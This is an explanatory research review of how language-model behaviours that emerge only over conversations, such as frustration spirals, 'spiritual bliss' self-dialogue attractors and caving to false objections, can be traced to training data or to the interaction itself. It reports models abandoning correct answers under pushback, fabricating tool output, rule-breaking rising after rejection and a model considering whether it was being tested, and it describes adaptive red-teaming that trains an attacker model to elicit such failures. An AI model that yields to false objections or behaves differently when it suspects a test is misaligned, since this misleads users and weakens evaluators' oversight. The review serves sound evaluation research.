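# Can dataset audits explain persistent language model behaviours that emerge only in interaction?

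## Dataset audits, behaviour in interaction, and what an explanation must do

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers set its weights, the numbers it uses to make predictions, by training it on very large collections of text. Chatbots and software agents run on such models. When a model behaves in a way its developer did not intend, the training text is an obvious place to look for the cause. In a dataset audit, researchers look for data that could have produced the behaviour by searching the text, sorting it with classifiers or estimating the influence of single examples.

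Some behaviours seem poorly suited to dataset audits because a single reply rarely shows them. Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* describes a two-hour conversation in 2023 between Microsoft's Bing chatbot and Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist with early access to it. The chatbot's replies grew stranger as the conversation went on, and it encouraged Roose to leave his wife. Its weights stayed the same throughout and only the conversation changed, so the conversation is a candidate cause alongside the training data.

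### What a model learns from, stage by stage

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts, the model processes billions or trillions of examples and learns to predict how each one continues. The result is a base model, which has no default character. As Understanding AI points out, a base model asked for the capital of France might reply with more questions, about the capitals of Germany and Italy, because its data contains lists of such questions. Mid-training continues the same kind of learning on a smaller, more selective mix of data.

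Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant with a fairly steady persona, meaning a recurring set of traits. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example responses written by people or other models. Preference tuning shifts the model towards the better of two responses to the same prompt. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own responses, known as rollouts, and a reward signal favours some over others. The reward may be based on human judgements or on an automatic check, such as whether code runs correctly.

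The Allen Institute for AI has published the training data for every stage of one family of models, so an outsider can see how much an auditor would have to read. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, 100 billion of mid-training and another 50 or 100 billion to extend the length of text the model can handle. Supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning follow, each with its own dataset. The mid-training mix deliberately includes instructions and worked reasoning, so an auditor who read only the post-training data would miss some of the assistant-style text the model was trained on.

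RL poses a different difficulty because the model generates responses during training, and the reward acts on those responses. The RL dataset for Olmo 3 consists of prompts, so unless the developer saves the rollouts (the generated responses), even a complete release of the data leaves out most of the text that shaped the model at this stage. An auditor can still examine the prompts and the reward, and compare checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) from before and after RL.

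### Audits, single replies and conversations

A static audit does not require running the model in conversation. Dataset audits are static, and so is the most common kind of behavioural test, in which a researcher sends fixed prompts and scores one reply to each. In an interactive test, the model replies, a partner answers, and the model replies again to a history that includes its own earlier replies. The partner may be a person, a simulated user, another model, or a tool environment such as a web shop or a code terminal.

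A static test can include a long conversation in its prompt, so the length of the text is not what separates the two. What matters is who wrote the history. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *BACAM*, ran into this while merging several specialised agents into one model. The merged model's actions determined what it observed next, so fixed prompts, or trajectories recorded from the original specialists, might not cover the histories it would reach. They therefore collected training trajectories from the merged model itself. (A trajectory is the full sequence of messages and actions in one interaction.)

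In a hypothetical case, a company releases a maths tutor built on a language model. It answers single questions politely and, for the most part, correctly. But if a student says "no, that's wrong" five times in a row, the tutor apologises at length, calls itself useless and finally gives up. This is an interaction-dependent behaviour, meaning one that is rare or absent in replies to fresh single prompts but appears once an exchange has developed.

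Saying that the tutor's despondency "persists" could mean four things. It may continue across turns, so that the tutor is still apologising after the student has turned friendly. It may recur across conversations that each start from an empty history, so that on the model's side they share only the weights. It may recur across sessions in which something does carry over, such as a stored memory or a file of notes, which may then also be a cause. Or it may recur across model versions, because the successor was trained on some of the same data, with the same reward, or on text that the earlier model wrote.

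Real models have shown behaviour much like the invented tutor's. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) gave nine models unsolvable number puzzles and ordinary questions, rejected their answers turn after turn, and had another model rate each reply for frustration from 0 to 10. The mean rating for Google's Gemma 27B rose from 1.5 at the first turn to 5.5 at the eighth, so a test that stopped at the first reply would have found very little frustration. More than 70% of Gemma 27B's eight-turn runs reached a rating of 5 or higher, compared with under 1% for every model outside the Gemma and Gemini families.

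How long such a state lasts can depend on the measure. In *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026), a model faced repeated rejection and then a recovery turn. By that turn a judge no longer rated the model as frustrated, but the negative feelings it reported when asked were still above their usual level. Rejection also affected the model's conduct. Its rate of rule-breaking was 0.49 after seven neutral turns and 0.65 after seven rejections, though the effect did not carry over to a separate arithmetic task. A claim of persistence therefore needs a stated measure, task and span of time.

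### Acquisition, onset and prevention

The ethologist Nikolaas Tinbergen separated four questions about any animal behaviour: its function, its mechanism, its development in the individual and its evolutionary history. *Machine behaviour* (Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues, 2019) applies these questions to machines. Development covers how a machine acquires a behaviour, whether from its engineers' design choices, from training data or from its own experience. Mechanism covers what triggers and generates the behaviour in a particular environment, and the paper holds that it depends on the environment as much as on the algorithm. In the paper's example, either learning or evolution can fairly explain a bird's song, but a complete understanding needs both.

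For the despondent tutor, the developmental question is how the model acquired a disposition to reply in this way, and the mechanistic question is what starts the despondency in a given conversation and what keeps it going. Evolutionary history matters mainly for recurrence across model versions, since developers reuse datasets and code. A developer will also want to know what change would prevent the behaviour, which Tinbergen had no reason to ask.

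A remedy can work without revealing the cause, so evidence about preventing a behaviour should be considered separately from evidence about how a model acquired it. Aspirin, for example, relieves headaches that weren't caused by a lack of aspirin. Soligo and colleagues tuned Gemma on 280 pairs of replies to number puzzles, training it to prefer the calm reply in each pair to the frustrated one. The share of replies with a frustration rating of 5 or more fell from 35% to 0.3%. This is strong evidence that tuning can prevent the behaviour, but weak evidence about how Gemma acquired it. Their evidence about acquisition comes from comparing models before and after post-training. The base models of Gemma, Qwen and OLMo wrote text with about the same level of distress, and post-training raised that level in Gemma and lowered it in the other two. Because they had no access to the details of Gemma's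 post-training, they could trace the increase to that stage but couldn't identify which part of it was responsible.

The tuning made a distress spiral much less likely to begin, but it did not reliably stop one already under way. When the same researchers started the retuned model partway through a very distressed reply, 38% of its continuations were still rated 5 or higher.

The effect of supervised fine-tuning also varies between settings. Fine-tuning on 650 calm replies failed to reduce Gemma's frustration. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* reports that supervised fine-tuning did reduce frustration under rejection, using 6,000 of the model's own correct maths solutions, narrated calmly, and 1,500 episodes in which the model found and fixed a planted error. The results do not contradict each other, because the data and test conditions differed, but they show that one can infer little about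 where a behaviour came from based on which fine-tuning removes it.

### Policy, partner and trajectory

Some notation makes the division between training and conversation exact. Write h for the history, everything in the model's context before its next reply, and a for the reply. Training produces a set of weights, and the weights define a policy π(a | h), the probability of each possible reply given the history. The partner has a rule of its own, E(u | h, a), the probability of each next message u given the history and the reply just made. The new history h₂ is the old one, h₁, with a₁ and u₂ added at the end, and so on. The probability of a whole trajectory with n replies is then

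P(trajectory) = P(h₁) × π(a₁ | h₁) × E(u₂ | h₁, a₁) × π(a₂ | h₂) × E(u₃ | h₂, a₂) × … × π(aₙ | hₙ)

Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) describe dialogue in these terms in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*. *MIMESIS* (2026), on training agents with simulated users, also treats the distribution of trajectories as the joint product of the agent, the user and the task environment.

Training affects this formula only through π. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the tutor writes a despondent reply with probability 0.01 at the first turn or after any neutral message. After a rejection, the probability is 0.1 if its previous reply was calm and 0.8 if that reply was despondent. With the same weights, the probability of a despondent eighth reply then depends on the student and the software. It is 0.01 if the student always says "go on". If the student rejects every reply, the probability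 at each turn is 0.1 plus 0.7 times the probability at the turn before, and it reaches about 0.31 by the eighth reply. If the student rejects every reply but the software hides the tutor's own earlier replies, and the tutor then responds as it would after a calm one, the probability stays at 0.1.

So knowing that the weights came from training can still leave the conversation unexplained. A defender of dataset audits might answer that training also fixed the 0.01, the 0.1 and the 0.8, and that the student merely selects among dispositions already present. That is true of π, but an auditor reads the data, and π also depends on the starting model, the reward, the training procedure and how the network generalises to histories that its data never contained. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) shows how much the starting model can matter.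 In two of its comparisons, fine-tuning shifted how often a model changed its answer after pushback by 19 to 37 points in three runs of Llama-3.1-8B, but by roughly one point or less in Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B.

Unfamiliar histories become more of a problem as a conversation lengthens. Wang and colleagues compare a model with whoever produced the conversations in its training logs. Let ε be the average gap between their reply probabilities at a single turn. Each gap can lead the model into a history that the logs do not contain, and the mismatch in histories at any turn can be as large as the sum of all the earlier gaps. With the same ε at each of eight turns, the upper limit on the difference in total reward is proportional to 36ε, compared with 8ε if the histories had stayed the same. This limit shows how far small differences could compound, not how far they usually do. Their example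 is again a maths tutor, which this time makes a mistake in its first reply. When the student objects, the tutor faces a kind of history that is absent from its clean, expert-written logs.

The same arithmetic applies to errors in E. Simulated users often accept wrong answers that a person would reject, and Wang and colleagues show that these discrepancies can add up over turns. If the simulated student in an interactive test of the despondent tutor is too agreeable, it will never give the rejections that trigger the behaviour.

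### Three possible answers

One possibility is that identifiable training examples explain the behaviour, perhaps dialogues in which an assistant despairs after its third correction. This could be true even of a behaviour that takes many turns to appear, because training data can also contain many turns, as the preference data for Olmo 3's chat variant does. If this explanation is right, searches and influence scores (estimates of how much each example contributed) should lead to the examples, and a model trained without them should not show the behaviour.

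Another possibility is that training explains the behaviour although no identifiable set of examples does. The behaviour may come from the small effects of a great deal of ordinary text, or from a gap in training, such as a lack of practice at recovering from mistakes. A reward can also be responsible, as when one spread goblin metaphors through a model's replies.

People can read all of a small fine-tuning dataset and still fail to predict how it will change a model. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, built an automated search that produced 6,575 fine-tuning sets of about 150 examples each, which look ordinary but change a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects. In tests on 64 complete sets, machine-learning researchers correctly predicted an induced behaviour in 63% of trials, where guessing would have scored 50%. A frontier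 language model scored 86%, which suggests that the sets contained usable clues. The search favoured sets that readers would misjudge, so the 63% is not an estimate for training data in general.

The remaining possibility is that the interaction is a further cause, which researchers must study directly. Soligo and colleagues have some evidence for this in Gemma, which suggests that rejection contributed to the model's frustration and that its own frustrated replies contributed a good deal more. When they replaced the rejections with neutral messages such as "okay" and "go on", frustration stayed flat across turns. When they kept the rejections but hid the model's earlier replies from it, about 14% of replies to the impossible puzzles rated 5 or higher by the fifth turn, compared with roughly 80% when it could see them.

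These answers compete only when they address the same question. The best current account of how Gemma acquired the disposition is that post-training amplified it, through examples or rewards that nobody outside Google can identify. The best account of what starts the behaviour and keeps it going is rejection together with the model's own earlier replies. To separate these contributions, an experimenter has to vary one factor of the trajectory formula at a time, either by changing the training data and keeping the partner the same or by keeping the weights and changing the conversation.

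## Establishing that the behaviour persists and depends on interaction

Searching the training data is worth the effort only once researchers have shown that the behaviour persists and depends on interaction. For the despondent maths tutor, they would define what counts as a despondent reply and score the tutor's answers to fresh questions. Then they would run long conversations in which a student rejects every answer, and others of the same length in which the student only says "go on". They would repeat both with different students and different random seeds (numbers that determine the randomness in a model's replies). Towards the end of the conversations with rejections, the student would turn friendly, so that the researchers could count how many turns the despondency lasts after the rejections stop.

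Researchers need to set the scoring rule before they read the transcripts, or they could fit it to what they find. The simplest rule is to search for a phrase, which anyone can repeat but which misses a tutor that expresses despair in other words. Many researchers therefore use a second language model as a judge and compare its scores with human ones. *Beyond the Assistant Turn* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle, 2026) used a judge to decide whether a message was a genuine response to the conversation before it. The judge's agreement with human annotators was 0.726 on the kappa scale, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

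Researchers have to repeat the whole conversation, because each reply depends on the ones before it. Ten conversations of eight turns therefore give 80 replies but only ten independent trials. A small number of conversations also limits how strong the evidence can be. Five rejecting and five neutral conversations can be divided into two groups of five in 252 ways. A permutation test calculates the share of those divisions that would show a difference at least as large as the observed one, so it cannot give a two-sided p-value below 2/252, or about 0.008.

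### Long prompts and live conversations

By the eighth reply, a model has a long context, and it may do worse with any long text, whoever wrote it. Researchers can separate the effects of length and interaction by testing the tutor under several conditions.

| What comes before the scored reply | What a higher rate than in the row above would point to |
|---|---|
| A fresh question | |
| Unrelated text as long as the conversation, then the question | Length |
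| One long message describing five rejected answers, then the question | The content of the exchange |
| A conversation with five rejected answers, all written by another model | The turn-by-turn form |
| A live conversation in which the student rejects five of the tutor's own answers | The tutor's own earlier replies |

If the rate of despondency jumps as soon as one message describes the rejections, a single prompt is enough to produce the behaviour, and researchers can study it with static tests. The results point to the tutor's own replies only if the rate jumps in the last row and the student follows the same script in the last two rows. For the unrelated text, *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) used 59 turns of Wikipedia prose formatted as a dialogue.

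*TURNWISE* (Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2026) similarly compared models' answers to a fresh question with their answers after a conversation written by another model, though it measured the general quality of replies rather than one behaviour. It took requests from AlpacaEval, a standard set of single prompts, and placed related questions before each one to make conversations of up to eight user turns. That limit kept weakness with very long text from affecting the scores. Each final request made sense by itself, so a model could answer it with or without the earlier turns. GPT-4 wrote all the earlier replies, so every model had the same history. GPT-4.1 then judged whether each model answered the request better or worse after the conversation than without it.

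A score of 50% would mean that the conversation made no difference. Nine of the ten models scored below that, including Olmo 3.1 32B (34.0%), GPT-5 Chat (40.2%) and GPT-5.2 (47.6%). Only Qwen 3 8B scored above it, at 53.2%. Doing well on single prompts did not prevent a low score, since GPT-5 Chat had the best single-prompt results of the ten and Llama 3.1 8B the worst, but they scored the same against their own baselines.

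Training data can provide part of the remedy. Graf and colleagues fine-tuned an early version of Olmo 3 7B on 10,000 synthetic conversations, which raised its score against its own baseline from 30.1% to 42.9% but somewhat weakened its instruction-following and general knowledge. As with the retuning of Gemma, this improvement is only weak evidence about the cause of the behaviour.

The benchmark is still a static test. GPT-4 wrote the conversation histories, so the benchmark cannot measure the harm that a model's own earlier replies do. A tutor whose replies would have deteriorated by the fifth turn is instead tested at that turn with GPT-4's sensible answers as its history.

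### Searching for conversations that fail

Whoever writes a fixed test has to guess which messages will trigger a behaviour before seeing how the model replies. *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares fixed tests with two methods that learn from a model's replies. One behaviour it studies is abandoning a correct answer when the user wrongly objects, for which the fixed tests were 73 conversations from an earlier benchmark. The offline method trained a small model on 140,000 existing conversations to guess which user message would lead to a given reply. In the adaptive method, a small model wrote a message, the target model replied, and an automatic rule rewarded the small model if the reply showed the behaviour. Over a few thousand exchanges, this reinforcement learning made the successful kinds of message more common.

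None of the fixed tests produced the behaviour in Llama 3.1 8B or Qwen3 8B. The offline method succeeded in 0.9% of attempts on Llama and 6.5% on Qwen. The adaptive method had two versions, one that wrote one message and one that wrote two. The better version succeeded in 51.6% of attempts on each of these models. Across five models, the average was 45%, using the better version for each model.

Adaptive questioning did not always work better than fixed tests. When the behaviour was ignoring a preference the user had stated earlier, the fixed tests succeeded 25% of the time on average and the adaptive method 19%. The adaptive method did better only on the two largest models, where the fixed tests' success rate had fallen to 5%.

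One transcript shows how the adaptive method gets its results. Qwen3 8B correctly named Novak Djokovic as the winner of the 2021 Australian Open. After a first objection, it apologised for any confusion but kept its answer. The small model's next message treated the apology as an admission of error and claimed that an official website named Alexander Zverev. Qwen3 8B then wrote that it had made a mistake and gave a score for a final that Zverev did not play in. The second objection relied on the apology, so a fixed test written in advance could not have included it.

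The 51.6% is not the rate at which ordinary users would meet the behaviour. In the notation of the previous section, the search leaves the policy π alone and replaces the partner's rule E with one trained to produce failures. Huang and colleagues found that it usually settled on a single pattern, here an indignant claim that the assistant had just said something wrong. The rate in ordinary use is instead an average over the messages that people actually send:

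P(behaviour) = Σ P(message) × P(behaviour | message)

If such a message appeared in one conversation in 1,000 and elicited the behaviour half the time, it would account for one failure in every 2,000 conversations. The search shows that a particular message can elicit the behaviour.

A search that finds nothing is weaker evidence than one that finds the behaviour, because another search might have succeeded. The small model usually played the user for only two turns before it began writing as an assistant, so Huang and colleagues limited attempts to two messages in their main experiments. A method with that limit would probably miss a spiral that takes eight turns to develop.

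### Claude in conversation with itself

The best-known attractor appears without a hostile questioner. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a document describing its tests of the model, reported that when two instances of Claude talked to each other, they drifted into what it called a "spiritual bliss" attractor state. According to the summary in Ko and Geiping's *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), more than 90% of these conversations moved from philosophical exploration to mutual gratitude and finally to symbols and very few words. An example of the style is the line "All gratitude in one spiral, all recognition in one turn", quoted at the start of Bowman and Fish's interview *Claude Finds God*. Rodriguez, introducing another interview with Kyle Fish, who led the work at Anthropic, adds that the state recurred across several experiments and even after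 adversarial openings.

Other companies' models can reach the same state. Lopez-Sola and colleagues had seven models each hold five dialogues with themselves. Each dialogue was 60 messages long and began with "Hello!" and an instruction that the two speakers were free to explore any topic. A judge model sorted the dialogues into six phases, and the last two, meditative language and symbolic compression, counted as spiritual. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B reached these phases within the first half of the dialogue and stayed there. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly stayed in earlier phases.

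Short, repetitive messages are a sign of the final phase, but two speakers also produce them when saying goodbye. Lopez-Sola and colleagues' scoring rule therefore accepted the final phase only if the dialogue had already spent some time in an advanced one. A rule designed for one attractor can also miss another. In one dialogue, two instances of Grok kept returning to an imagined lawsuit about a flood, opening message after message with "Let's stay inside the flood docket". The judge assigned this dialogue to the first phase, although it was plainly stuck.

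Lopez-Sola and colleagues suggest that the attractor reflects the dynamics of dialogue itself rather than a particular model or prompt, but their results give reasons to doubt this. Three of the seven models mostly stayed out of the attractor, and the opening of the dialogue also mattered. All five of DeepSeek's standard dialogues became spiritual, but none did in three further runs that kept the same instruction and began with an arithmetic problem. DeepSeek's weights make the state likely from only some starting points, so researchers need to specify which ones their claims about the attractor cover.

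The most common topic also changes from one version of Claude to the next. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, an online summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes 200 self-conversations of 30 turns for each of seven Claude models. Consciousness was the most common topic for Sonnet 4 (about 72% of conversations) and Opus 4 (about 35%). For Haiku 4.5 it was the conversation itself (about 50%), and for Opus 4.6 it was "performativity" (about 46%). Topics are a rougher measure than the spiritual phases, but these figures don't support the idea that successive versions simply inherit one fixed end state.

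To test whether any effects lasted beyond the exchange, Lopez-Sola and colleagues placed each finished dialogue in the model's context and then asked survey questions one at a time. On average, the six models surveyed this way described the world as better, safer, more enticing and more alive than they had without a dialogue. The instruction alone raised the scores less. The effect of history was starker in Claude Haiku 4.5, which answered all 42 questions of a worldview survey from an empty context but declined all 42 when its own dialogue was in context. Its behaviour carried over to a new task, but only while the dialogue remained in context.

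### Style, goals and beliefs

Ko and Geiping looked for attractors in a more structured setting: 20-turn debates in which one speaker was told to support a view and the other to oppose it. The debates covered 20 topics, including school uniforms and the death penalty, and paired either two instances of the same model or two different models. Ko and Geiping converted each reply into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers that is similar for texts with similar wording and meaning. They then subtracted each topic's average embedding and examined where the final replies, or endpoints, fell.

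They summarise the same-model debates with a basin separation score. Let W(A) be the average squared distance of model A's endpoints from their own centre. Let d²(A, B) be the average squared distance between an endpoint of A and an endpoint of B. The score for A uses whichever other model is nearest:

S(A) = min d²(A, B) / W(A), taken over all B other than A

Every model scored above 1, with a range from 1.50 to 4.08, and Ko and Geiping conclude that each has a region of its own. The score cannot fall below 1, however. If D(A, B) is the average squared distance of B's endpoints from A's centre, then

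d²(A, B) = W(A) + D(A, B)

so S(A) is always 1 plus D(A, B) / W(A) for the nearest model. Two models with identical endpoints would score 2, and four of the eight models in the comparison scored less than that.

Ko and Geiping's other measures give weaker evidence. After reducing the embeddings to two dimensions, they calculated the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is near 0 when clusters overlap heavily. Grouping endpoints by model gave 0.066, a weak separation, though random relabelling almost never matched it. An attractor should also bring conversations with different starting points closer together. In the full embeddings, the spread across topics shrank over the debate for three models and grew for five.

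The controls are more persuasive than the separation score. The conversations still separated by model when both speakers had the neutral role of "discussant", so the assigned disagreement did not create the pattern. Selected debates also ended in comparable regions when they were repeated with three random seeds. The model therefore has a repeatable influence on where a conversation goes, though the regions are broad and the topic still matters.

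A model's endpoint also depends on its partner. When two different models debated each other, their endpoints were on average 23.6% closer together than when each debated itself. GPT-4.1 nano moved about two-thirds of the way towards its partner's usual endpoint, and Claude Haiku 4.5 moved about a quarter of the way. A tendency measured with one partner may therefore look much weaker or much stronger with another.

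None of this shows that a model holds a stable goal or belief, because embeddings are sensitive to style. Claude Haiku's partners, for example, adopted its bold type and its habit of commenting on the conversation and talking about ending it. Ko and Geiping also had each speaker rate its agreement with statements about the topic after every turn. Grok's text grew more like its opponents' while its stated position stayed different from theirs, so text can converge without agreement. Some GPT speakers told to oppose a proposal became more supportive of it. However, the ratings record only what a model writes when asked.

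Evidence of a goal would have to come from the model's choices, for instance whether it steers the conversation back after its partner changes the subject, or whether it gives something up to do so. An experimenter could also edit the history and see whether the conversation returns to the same subject. The surveys in *Worldviews in Large Language Models* do not establish whether the model has a goal, since a model that has just written pages of serene prose may answer the next question serenely only because it is continuing in the same style.

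Lopez-Sola and colleagues also tested how models respond to 300 requests for hazardous scientific information. All five models with room to improve gave more safe responses after a self-dialogue, and the increase was larger after spiritual dialogues than after others. But the spiritual dialogues came mostly from Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek, and the others from Grok and GPT-4.1 nano, so the comparison is largely between models. In DeepSeek, a dialogue about arithmetic also reduced the rate of harmful answers. A long self-dialogue can evidently affect a separate task, but there is little evidence that a spiritual outlook is responsible.

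### Artificial partners and recognised tests

Interactive tests usually replace people with models, which cost less and can continue a conversation for as long as the experiment requires. Shekkizhar and colleagues tested what 11 models write when asked to produce the user's next turn. When the most probable token was selected at each step, five of eight Qwen3.5 models produced no genuine follow-ups on a set of school maths problems. They tended to restate the question or continue as the assistant. Larger models were no better at this, although accuracy on the problems rose with size from about 41% to 96.8%. Random sampling increased the rate of genuine follow-ups for some models, and Qwen3.5-27B reached 22%.

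These models had no instructions to imitate a person, so the figures describe their default behaviour, not the best a simulated user can do. Instructions only partly solve the problem, since Huang and colleagues' small model kept abandoning the user's role despite a prompt meant to hold it there. The direction of the error depends on what the simulated user does instead. If it restates the question, the test underestimates the tutor's despondency, as it would with an overly agreeable student. If it starts writing as an assistant, the test becomes a conversation between two assistants, which may show a spiritual drift that no student would ever see. Researchers should therefore score the partner's messages as well as the model's, and run at least some of the conversations with people.

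A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. Rathod (2026), in a blog post on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model privately considered whether it was being tested. The post does not show how often this happened or whether it changed the model's behaviour. When Claude Haiku 4.5 refused the worldview survey, its reply mentioned that the conversation had turned into a philosophical survey. To check whether models were relying on wording seen in training, Lopez-Sola and colleagues reworded all 18 questions of their other, published survey and found almost the same scores, with a correlation of 0.99. This makes memorised wording an unlikely explanation, but the models could still have recognised the reworded questions as a survey.

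In a long test, a simulated partner gives the model more clues with every turn that the conversation is artificial. If the rate of despondency climbs over eight turns, the cause might be growing suspicion rather than rejection. The neutral conversations help to separate the two explanations if they use the same simulated student, because many of the clues then accumulate in both kinds of conversation, while the rejections occur in only one. The separation is incomplete because eight rejections in a row are themselves suspicious, since a real student would probably have ended the conversation by then. Records of real conversations are the natural check, but for most commercial models only the developer has them.

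## Finding training examples that may be responsible

Once tests have shown that the despondent tutor reacts to repeated rejection, researchers can search its training data for examples that might have taught it this reaction. They cannot read trillions of tokens, so they rank the examples and read those near the top. The table compares four common ranking methods.

| Method | What the auditor supplies | What each example receives | Cost | Typical error |
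|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text search | Words, or a sample reply | A score for matching words | Low enough for a whole pretraining dataset | Misses paraphrases and matches repeated templates |
| Language model judge | A description of the behaviour | A rating | At least one model call per example | Gives low ratings to harmless-looking examples that still matter |
| Gradient-based influence | Replies that show the behaviour, and the model's weights | An estimate of how the behaviour would change if the example counted for more | A gradient for every example, and often an estimate of curvature | Becomes inaccurate for large changes to the data |
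| Activation comparison | Replies with and without the behaviour, and the model's weights | A measure of similarity inside the network | One run of the model over each example | Favours related content whether or not it caused the behaviour |

### Searching for words

For the tutor, an auditor might search for dialogues in which an assistant calls itself useless after a correction. The simplest search is for an exact phrase. Ranking formulas such as BM25 score each document by how many of the query's words it contains, with more weight on rare words. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rewriting History* that almost anything more elaborate than a search for terms takes too much computing power for datasets of billions of documents.

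Documents can share words with a query and still be irrelevant. Nadkarni and colleagues give the example of a document that mentions Paris and France but never states that Paris is the capital. To test how much the matching documents explain, they took facts that a model had learned by a certain point in pretraining, rewrote the documents that matched them, and repeated that part of the training. The matches did not fully account for the model's ability to answer questions about those facts.

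Fine-tuning data is also hard to search because many examples share a template. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 ranking methods on models fine-tuned for tasks such as maths and coding. Repeated instructions and persona descriptions often seemed to drive the BM25 rankings. If thousands of the tutor's training dialogues open with the same instruction to be patient, a search based on a whole conversation might return those and miss a dialogue about cookery in which the assistant despairs.

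Keyword searches work best when the auditor already knows which word matters. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) studied Tülu 3, a model whose post-training data is public. Tülu 3 sometimes wrote unrequested code when a prompt used formal vocabulary. The word "elucidate" occurs about 2,000 times in its training data, with 85% of those occurrences in a single coding dataset. A keyword search can confirm this in moments, but an auditor who had seen only the unwanted code would have had no reason to search for "elucidate".

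### Using language models to read the data

The language models used to score replies can also rate training examples. They catch paraphrases but may give low ratings to examples that look ordinary yet still change the model, such as those in the fine-tuning sets that Ye and colleagues produced.

Murray and colleagues instead had language models describe the data. They built two tools, SURF to search for unwanted behaviours and TURF to trace them to training examples. SURF starts from a description of a failure, such as contradicting a user who is right, and a long list of possible prompt attributes, such as being in Russian. In each round, it repeatedly chooses a set of up to five attributes, and a model writes a prompt that has all of them. The target model replies, and a judge scores the reply from 0 to 100. Attributes from the highest-scoring prompts are more likely to be chosen in the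 next round. A typical run has 20 rounds of 360 prompts.

Murray and colleagues' search found misplaced behaviours in every model they tested, including Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models. For example, when asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 13. Rewording the prompts lowered the failure rates only slightly, so most failures did not depend on the exact wording.

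To trace failures, TURF first has a model list ten attributes of every training prompt and ten of every response, or about 19 million attributes for Tülu 3's 940,000 examples. TURF sorts the prompt attributes into 25,000 clusters of similar meaning. Given a failure, a model picks out the attribute of the reply that made it a failure, such as "provides extensive code examples". TURF then retrieves the 1,000 most similar response attributes in the training data and counts how many of the accompanying prompts fall into each cluster. The suspected trigger is the attribute of the failing prompt whose cluster has the highest count. For the unwanted code, it was formal and elaborate vocabulary, with a count of 831 out of 1,000.

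An attribute that is common throughout the dataset would also have a high count, so the count alone is weak evidence. The concentration of "elucidate" in one coding dataset makes the explanation more convincing. An experiment on another of Tülu 3's failures provides stronger evidence. The model sometimes denied true statements about inventors, such as that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Its training data contained about 250 examples in which a question of the same form had a false premise, such as when James Watt invented the aeroplane, and the response corrected it. Murray and colleagues trained models with different numbers of these examples. Removing the false-premise questions made the denials less common, and so did adding questions with true premises. This suggests that both the false-premise examples and the lack of examples to balance them contributed to the behaviour.

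Even fewer examples can have a visible effect. Training on just 220 prompts taught Tülu 3 to say that the Allen Institute for AI had made it, and it sometimes told users that the institute had also made other companies' models.

Murray and colleagues examined only the supervised fine-tuning data, although they tested the model, Tülu 3, after reinforcement learning. In one case, they could trace a habit from this data through the later stages of training. In one maths dataset, 23% of prompts contained LaTeX, a typesetting code, compared with 0.07% in the other maths data, and 65% of the dataset's responses used a Python tool for algebra. Tülu 3 has no access to this tool and can make up its output. Adding LaTeX to test questions made the model try to use the tool 50% more often and lowered its accuracy, even after reinforcement learning on maths.

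### Deriving the influence score

An influence score estimates how training on an example changed the model, whereas searches and judges assess the example itself. Let θ be the model's weights and ℓ(z, θ) the loss on training example z, the measure of error that training reduces. Let L(θ) be the average loss over all n examples, and suppose training ended at weights θ* that minimize L. The gradient ∇L, which lists the slope of L with respect to each weight, is then zero at θ*.

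Now give z a small extra weight ε, so that training minimises L(θ) + εℓ(z, θ). At the new minimum, which we can call θ′, the slopes must cancel:

∇L(θ′) + ε∇ℓ(z, θ′) = 0

If ε is small, θ′ is close to θ*, and the slope of L at θ′ is approximately H(θ′ − θ*). H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that records how each slope changes as each weight moves. Substituting this into the equation, and using z's gradient at θ*, gives

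θ′ − θ* ≈ −ε H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ*)

The gradient ∇ℓ(z, θ*) points in the direction in which the loss on z rises fastest, and the minus sign means that the weights move the opposite way. The inverse Hessian H⁻¹ adjusts for the rest of the data. It makes the change larger in directions where the average loss is nearly flat, because moving that way barely raises the average loss on the other examples, and smaller where the average loss rises steeply.

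The last step connects the weights to a behaviour. Let φ be any smooth measure of it, such as the log-probability of one of the tutor's despondent replies. Multiplying the movement of the weights by the slope of φ gives

influence of z on φ = −∇φ(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ*)

A large positive score means that giving z more weight would make the despondent reply more likely. Removing z corresponds to ε = −1/n.

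We can check the estimate's accuracy on a model with one weight. Suppose the model learns to predict the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, and the loss on each is half the squared error. The best weight is the average, 4, and the Hessian is 1. The slope of the loss on the number 10 is 4 − 10 = −6, so the formula predicts that removing the 10 will shift the weight by −6/4 = −1.5. Retraining without the 10 gives a weight of 2, so the actual shift is −2. If we remove the 3 as well, the predicted shift is −1.25 and the actual shift is −2.5. The formula is almost exact when we remove one example from a million, but poor when we remove half the dataset.

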